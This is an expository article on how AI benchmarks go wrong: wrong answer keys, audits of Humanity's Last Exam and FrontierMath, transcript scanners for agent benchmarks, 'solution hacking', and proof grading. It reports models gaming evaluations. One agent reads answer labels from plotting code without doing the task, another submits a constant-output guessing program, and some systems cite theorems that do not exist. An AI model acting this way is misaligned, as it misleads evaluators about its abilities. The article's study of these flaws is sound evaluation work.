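Items that survive a strict screen are more likely to be broken than the original drafts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes/no drafts have the wrong key. In the worst case, the models answer those 50 correctly, but the grader marks every answer wrong and all 50 survive. If the models only guess at the other 950, about 30 of those survive, and 63% of the finished set has a wrong key. The share is 18% for four-option items and stays at 5% for open items with no realistic chance of a lucky guess. If the screen also keeps items that were marked correct once, the first two figures fall to 22% and 8%.

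Real models do not guess independently. If all five tend to say "no" when unsure, the screen keeps most of the items whose correct answer is "yes" and discards most of the rest. The designer loses fewer items than if the models guessed independently, but ends up with a set in which "yes" is nearly always right.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models got wrong, and reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one. Both practices raise the risk of flawed questions. Soon after the release, Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, ran a bug bounty that rewarded the first person to report a significant error. Minor typos didn't count.

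In 2025, FutureHouse carried out an outside audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the researchers searched the literature on each question with an AI agent called Crow and brought in independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers, or about 95 questions, and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set.

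This is well above the 18% disagreement that Phan and colleagues found in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, but the two audits measured different things. A paper can contradict the answer key because the key is wrong, because the paper is wrong, or because the study was done under different conditions. An expert who doesn't know the paper may find nothing wrong with the key.

In 2026, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question, answer and reference solution was valid. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their final answers with the key. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept unchanged only the 668 questions where they found nothing wrong with the wording or the answer.

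The second stage covered questions that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently corrected each question, then its solution, then its answer, and in-house experts picked or combined the repairs. Each repair had to be the smallest change that worked and keep what the question was meant to test. This stage produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 undecided.

Many revisions changed only the reference solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so the audit does not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, about 37% of the answer keys in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine were invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors could not determine the validity of most keys.

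Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the audit. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer key had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, audited | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
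| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on the whole set are between a quarter and a third as large as those on the changed questions, so the audit must have changed the wording or answer key of roughly that share of the text-only questions. The models' ranking on the whole set did not change. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals, so the audit does not appear to have favored it.

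Every model in the table scored higher on the repaired questions than on the whole exam, Grok by 14 points. One likely reason is that the original screen removed questions when models' answers matched the key, so some easy questions got in only because their keys were wrong. Once the auditors corrected those keys, models' answers were marked right. The whole exam also probably still included the undecided questions, some of which may have no right answer, and this could have lowered its scores. Models also took part in the audit, which could have moved some keys toward the answers that models tend to give.

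One of the repairs illustrates the last possibility. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a draft model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model fills both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two roles with slightly different arithmetic. The revised key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory and is the answer a model that has learned the formula would give. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware could still defend the old answer. The question might have been better if it had specified whether it meant the theory or the hardware.

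### The FrontierMath revision

Experts reviewed FrontierMath from the beginning. Epoch AI originally reported that a second review of a random sample found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate it compared with those of other large benchmarks.

That estimate was far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. For the second version, released on June 12, Epoch AI revised 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so it had found errors in 42%.

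| | Original problems | Revised | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, lost 14% of them, while the lower tiers lost less than 2% of theirs. Errors were about equally common in Tier 4 and the lower tiers, so those in Tier 4 were evidently harder to fix.

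The early estimate may have been low because it counted only wrong answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. The two wrong answers alone give a rate close to 1 in 20. If the ten faults were in different problems, 29% of the sample was faulty, which is much nearer to the later figure. A designer who publishes an error rate should state which faults it includes.

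The revision raised scores "across the board" but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Similar rankings are to be expected, because broken items lower every model's score by about the same proportion. Suppose two models can solve 90% and 80% of sound problems. If 42% of a benchmark is unsolvable, they score 52% and 46%. Their order is still correct, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, and both look far less capable than they are.

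At scores this high, even a few remaining errors matter. If 5% of the revised problems were still broken, they would make up more than a third of the problems Fable 5 missed on Tiers 1–3. Outsiders can do little to find the broken ones because Epoch AI has published only 12 problems, keeping the rest private so they stay out of training data.

### The Leipzig corrections

The Leipzig organizers first let all the contributors read every question along with the models' answers and solutions, which led to corrections of several errors, some major. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. It flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, which the organizers raised with the authors. The authors made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the organizers removed three questions.

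Repeated test runs on the remaining 100 questions then revealed four more wrong answer keys. The authors changed three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given and the fourth to a different answer. Those three are among the 88 questions GPT-5.5 Pro solved, so it would have scored 85 with the old keys.

The authors, who know the mathematics best, made these changes themselves, and there is no reason to think the changes were wrong. But the organizers sent questions back for a final review only if no model had solved them, so the review would have missed a wrong answer key if a model had happened to make the same mistake.

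### Wrong keys that models share

An audit that starts from disagreements between models and the answer key is much more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. A wrong key lowers a model's score when the model answers correctly, and the disagreement reveals the error. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, its score rises and the question looks easy. This can happen if the question's author and the model learned the same textbook mistake, or if the author used a model to write the solution.

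Suppose 950 of 1,000 items have correct keys, and a model solves 760 of them. Another 40 have wrong keys, and the model answers them all correctly but gets no credit. The last ten also have wrong keys, but the model gives the same wrong answers as the key and gets a point for each.

| | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 760 + 10 | 77% |
| After correcting only the 40 visible errors | 760 + 40 + 10 | 81% |
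| With every key correct | 760 + 40 | 80% |

The audit has removed four fifths of the errors and made the score more accurate, but the score has gone from too low to slightly too high. This bias is larger when more of the wrong answer keys match the models' own wrong answers.

The score increases after the FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam revisions do not measure the size of this bias, because a perfect audit would also have raised scores. The original difficulty screen on Humanity's Last Exam offers some protection, because it rejected most questions where the models of the time matched the answer key, whether the key was right or wrong. However, newer models may share mistakes that the older ones did not make, and a benchmark without such a screen has no protection.

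A language model that reviews the mathematics directly, as in Leipzig, can in principle find a wrong answer in the key even when other models give the same answer, but it is less likely to if it shares their misconception. A designer can reduce this risk by using reviewer models from several developers and by hiding the models' answers from the human experts until the experts have written down their own.

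The random sample in step 3 is used to estimate how many errors remain. If experts solve 200 of the items that nearly all models get right and find no wrong keys, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such items have a wrong key. Publishing how many corrections raised scores and how many lowered them also helps. If every correction raised scores, the audit probably looked only at items that models failed.

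Patterns across many models can expose some of the shared errors. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, as anyone who reports only its average score implicitly does. Each item's statistics should then fall within a predictable range, and an expert should check the items that don't. For example, strong models should do better than weak ones on every item. If weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it, the answer key may contain a common mistake that the strong models avoid.

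On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that this method flagged were faulty. Truong and colleagues also had a language model review the questions first to save the experts time. The method needs results from models of varied ability, and it cannot find a mistake that all the models share. It can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest.

### Reading agents' transcripts

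A benchmark for agents can have faults that appear only when an agent works on the task, not when a person reads the questions. The evidence is in the transcript, the record of the agent's messages, commands and results, which is often too long for a person to read in full. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues had language models read transcripts instead.

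Each of their four "scanners" is a prompt with a grading guide that looks for one kind of fault: answers the agent could find without doing the task, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and tasks that an agent can pass by guessing. All four use the same scale, which has these meanings for guessing:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign that guessing could succeed |
| 1 | Ambiguous signs that it might |
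| 2 | A clear weakness that does not seem to affect the validity of the result |
| 3 | A clear weakness that changes how often agents pass |

The guessing scanner found most of its clear examples in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers and report the results. In some tasks, the answer is a label, an axis or a color in a chart, so there are few plausible answers. In other cases, an agent correctly guessed that a p-value was "<0.05" without finishing the task, because papers so often report that value.

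Guessable answers can also make other faults worse. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must run three programs and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code instead of running the programs. People gave this transcript a 3 for exposing the answer. Even without the code, a solver who knew the two labels would have an even chance of matching them to the right lines by guessing.

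Mohl and colleagues tested the guessing scanner on 256 transcripts from three benchmarks and had people grade 79 of them. They counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a flag and adjusted the results because they had oversampled flagged transcripts.

| Guessing scanner | Share of faulty transcripts flagged | Share of sound transcripts left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% |
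| Flag if either model does | 93% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 missed few cases, but there were so few confirmed examples that its true detection rate could be as low as 80%. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Together, these rates imply that about 60% of GPT-5.4's flags were right, in a sample where roughly one transcript in five had the fault. That share would be lower on a cleaner benchmark, falling to about a quarter if only 5% of the transcripts were faulty. In Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, nearly all of the flags for guessing that people reviewed were mistaken. The exception involved an agent that wrote a program to return the same number every time, on a task whose answer is a single digit. The program had a one in ten chance of passing but failed.

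The other scanners did worse. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the transcripts with exposed answers but only 25% of those with unclear answer formats. Sonnet's scanner for broken tools barely distinguished faulty transcripts from sound ones, probably because commands often fail in normal work and a reader needs to know which failures the designer intended. In CORE-Bench, for instance, installing missing software is part of the task.

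A scanner can detect only what happened in the transcripts it reads. If every agent did the work honestly, a task may look sound even though its answer is easy to guess, so a designer still has to count the plausible answers. A scanner also cannot detect faults in the scoring code, and it sometimes has to judge an answer without the answer key.

Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts an auditor has to check before concluding that fewer than 5% have a given fault. If human readers catch 80% of the faulty transcripts, they need to read about 75 and find no faults. A scanner that catches half needs to check about 120 with the same result. Both figures are for one model on one benchmark, and a newer model may find a shortcut the old one never tried.

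## Checking the working as well as the answer

A question can be nearly impossible to guess and still fail to test what its author intended. One problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. One model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until the product matched. It got the right answer, perhaps without using the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

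Numerical search is only one such route. Another model, asked for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, guessed one based on the golden ratio and checked that it fitted the terms it had. A model can also recall a candidate and check only some of the conditions. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, remembered thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped, without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Guess-resistant answers don't prevent any of this, because a solver can test candidates instead of relying on luck.

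### What counts as solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues, who published the study in August 2026, call this behavior solution hacking. They define a hack as a solution that reaches the right final answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem targets with a shortcut that experts would not accept. They ask whether the step is the crux of the problem, whether the shortcut bypasses the targeted skill, and whether the working shows that the answer must be right. A solver may use a different method from the reference solution, or try every case if they show that none is missing.

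Fitting a formula to computed values can be sound in one solution and a hack in another. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of research-level proofs, describes a problem about counting certain graphs for each value of a whole number g. GPT-5 worked out that the formula had to be a cubic whose coefficients repeat in a cycle of six, and then fitted it to computed values. The problem's author had done the same, and GPT-5 got full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed the first three values, then claimed without giving a reason that the formula was quadratic.

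Checking each step for mistakes doesn't reliably find shortcuts, since a shortcut such as a numerical search can be free of errors. When Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 15% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips.

### How common the shortcuts are

Ren and colleagues first had experts label 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A judge model had already flagged 107 of them, so the sample contained more suspect solutions than usual. Each solution had one expert, who labeled it and later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 46% of the mathematics solutions, 33% in chemistry and 27% in physics.

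The same three models then judged the solutions by majority vote, without seeing the answer key. No model judged its own work, so the other two both had to flag a solution for it to count as flagged. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the labeled solutions, whereas calling every solution clean would have given 65%. The panel's agreement corresponds to a Scott's π of about 0.45, well below the figures for good answer matchers.

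Eleven models attempted the contest problems and the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A set of strong models attempted the textbook problems. The table gives the share of solutions that the panel flagged.

| Problems | All models tested | Newest version in each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad and similar | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

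These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right answer and a shortcut that fails doesn't raise a score. The panel flagged 60% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only about 7% of those had the right answer. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged, which ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, is more useful for reading a leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
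|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Counting only unflagged answers moves Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5. But Gemini was on the panel and didn't vote on its own solutions, so flagging one required both remaining votes, rather than the two out of three required for the other models in the table. This may partly explain Gemini's low figure for flagged solutions.

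Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts, with one exception. On a shared set of problems, Claude Opus's shortcut rate fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7, then rose to 35% in version 4.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning rewards shortcuts, much as it rewards lucky guesses, but they did not test this.

### Whether the type of answer matters

Difficulty does not explain all the variation. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, is among the hardest benchmarks in the study, yet the panel flagged only 16% of its solutions, compared with 42% for the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. PHYBench asks for symbolic formulas, while many of the mathematics questions ask for a whole number or a particular object. A model can search through whole numbers and test each one, which is harder to do with formulas.

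Ren and colleagues call this link suggestive rather than causal. They compared existing benchmarks, which also differ in subject and source, and did not change the answer type of any problem. Subject alone could account for much of the gap, since within Humanity's Last Exam the panel flagged 27% of the physics solutions and 41% of the mathematics solutions. In physics, the judges also missed more of the shortcuts that experts had found. A better test would ask for the same result in two forms, as a general formula and as its value for particular numbers.

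### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested four instructions meant to discourage shortcuts on the three panel models. The strictest required a model to name its method before starting, to mark each key step as derived or guessed, and to decline the problem if any key step was a guess. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts, in the panel's judgment, fell from 34.7% to 31.3%.

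Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from answers with shortcuts and 3.4 from sound ones. Those 3.4 points are about a tenth of the sound answers, though Ren and colleagues describe the loss as small. In physics it was more than a fifth, so the instruction evidently made models give up on problems they could solve.

A milder instruction explained how the grading worked and allowed exhaustive search where a problem required it. This cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 12.6%, and the share of sound correct answers rose slightly, to 35.1%. The milder instruction looks like the better choice for a benchmark. However, the ordinary prompt gave models no way to abstain, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from forbidding shortcuts and how much from allowing models to abstain.

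An instruction may also teach a model to hide a shortcut. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026) compares this to a student who already knows the answer and works backward from it to write convincing steps.

### How far to trust the labels

The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but this depends on how common shortcuts are. If a share h of the solutions take a shortcut, a panel with these error rates flags

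0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

The panel would underestimate the share of solutions that took a shortcut only if the true share were more than about 30%. If 10% of the solutions took a shortcut, the panel would flag 21%, about twice the true rate.

The error rates can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions. The labeled sample probably contained more borderline cases than usual, because the first judge had picked out many of them. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the labels to match the ordinary mix of solutions. The correction used the first judge rather than the panel. It raised the estimates for the three labeled models in every subject, including physics, where they rose from about 13% to about 22%.

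The rates for hard problems as a whole are therefore probably too low, as Ren and colleagues say. This may not be true of the textbook problems or Gemini's correct answers, where shortcuts seem to be rarer.

The experts' labels are uncertain too, because only one person judged each solution. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same proofs, pairs of graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was correct but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was faulty.

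The label on the six-primes problem is open to dispute. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Once the model had found six primes with the right product, no other set of primes could be the answer, so its check was conclusive. In their guidelines, Ren and colleagues allow a solver to test candidates if this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. They count this solution as a hack because they think the problem called for a derivation from number theory, but estimating the size of the primes and testing nearby numbers is a natural way to solve it.

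The grading also accepted any number within 5% of the answer key, even for exact counts, so a rough numerical search could earn credit. The experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong key or conditions that nothing could satisfy.

### What short answers leave out

Short-answer problems would have limitations even if every shortcut could be detected. Schmitt argues in *IMProofBench*, a white paper that preceded the benchmark, that they do not resemble mathematical research, where the result is usually an argument. They also favor some fields over others. Problems in set theory and logic, for example, often have no natural numerical answer, so a benchmark that requires one will contain few problems from either field. This bias is present before any skew from converting multiple-choice items.

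The white paper proposes giving each problem a main question that requires a proof and several follow-up questions with short answers. Ideally, only someone who had solved the main question could answer all the follow-ups. For the graph-counting problem, one follow-up is to find the count at g = 10,000, which is 111,198,615,276. A model that extended the wrong pattern from a few small cases would give the wrong answer.

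Other follow-ups in the white paper are easier to guess. Three of them ask whether a claim holds for all finite groups, all finite abelian groups and all finite cyclic groups, respectively. Each class contains the next, so only four combinations of answers are consistent, and a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time.

In the finished benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but fully solved an estimated 49% of the main problems. The two figures cover partly different sets of problems, and a complete proof requires more than a correct number. Across models, the correlation between follow-up scores and the experts' grades was 0.51. Short answers are therefore some evidence of the ability to write proofs, but a designer could not use them to predict the grade of a particular proof.

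The gap between correct answers and correct reasoning used to be much wider. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis of 455 olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues. Only 12.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1 came with fully correct reasoning, and none of DeepSeek R1's did.

### Proofs that experts grade

First Proof is a series of tests that use problems mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in February without a grading scheme. They noted that a problem can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each one. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, the organizers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

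The organizers therefore used peer review to grade the second round, as a journal would. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems and had 30 experts grade the 39 solutions. Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two ratings.

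The experts found faults that an answer key could not have revealed. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. More generally, the solutions often explained routine steps in detail and the hardest steps only briefly.

Another problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The authors can prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they think it may hold up to 1/3. Two systems tried to prove it up to 1/3, and the experts rejected both solutions because they cited results that the sources do not contain. If a benchmark had used "p up to 1/3" as its answer key, both systems could have earned full credit for an unproved guess.

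This kind of grading takes a lot of work. The 39 solutions needed at least 78 reports, and the experts met at Harvard for two days to prepare them. If all 30 attended throughout, that is 60 days of expert work, or about a day and a half per solution. Every new system needs new grading. Running the systems cost much less, from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems to $4,799 for a system from UCLA that called the same model many times.

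Experts also disagree about grades. On IMProofBench's scale from 0 to 3, pairs of graders chose the same grade 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. Language models can grade proofs more cheaply, but *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses their grades only as an approximation and bases its main results on expert grading.

### Proofs that a computer checks

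A program can check a proof if the solver writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use this method for 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove each conjecture or its negation. These are in effect yes/no questions, but a correct guess gets no credit without a proof.

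The benchmark needs no answer key, which removes one source of error, but a question is still wrong if its Lean statement doesn't match the original conjecture. Contributors to an open library had already written 50 of the statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. The checker requires a proof of exactly the given statement and rejects any extra assumptions, which rules out proving an easier version.

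Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the short-answer FrontierMath. The gap between these scores does not measure the use of shortcuts, because nobody had solved the Erdős problems before and the models also had to write their proofs in Lean.

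Writing a proof in Lean can be a larger task than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from proving a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model can therefore have a correct proof but run out of money before writing it in Lean. This format also favors some fields, because problems that are hard to state in Lean cannot appear at all.

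| | First Proof, second batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, with unpublished solutions | 68, open in August 2026 |
| Grading | Two or three experts per solution | A program |
| Cost of running one system | $117 to $4,799 for the set | Up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the set |
| Cost of grading another system | Another round of expert reading | Almost nothing |

At the benchmark's budget, 68 attempts produced two solutions, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets, which brought total spending to over $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems by October 29, so tests of later models may have to leave those out.

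A designer with hundreds of short-answer questions can't practically apply either method to every solution, but can have experts read a random sample of those that reach the correct answer. If 20 of 100 sampled solutions take a shortcut, the estimated shortcut rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Each question's writer should record which ways of solving it count before seeing any solutions, because cases like the six primes are much harder to settle afterwards.
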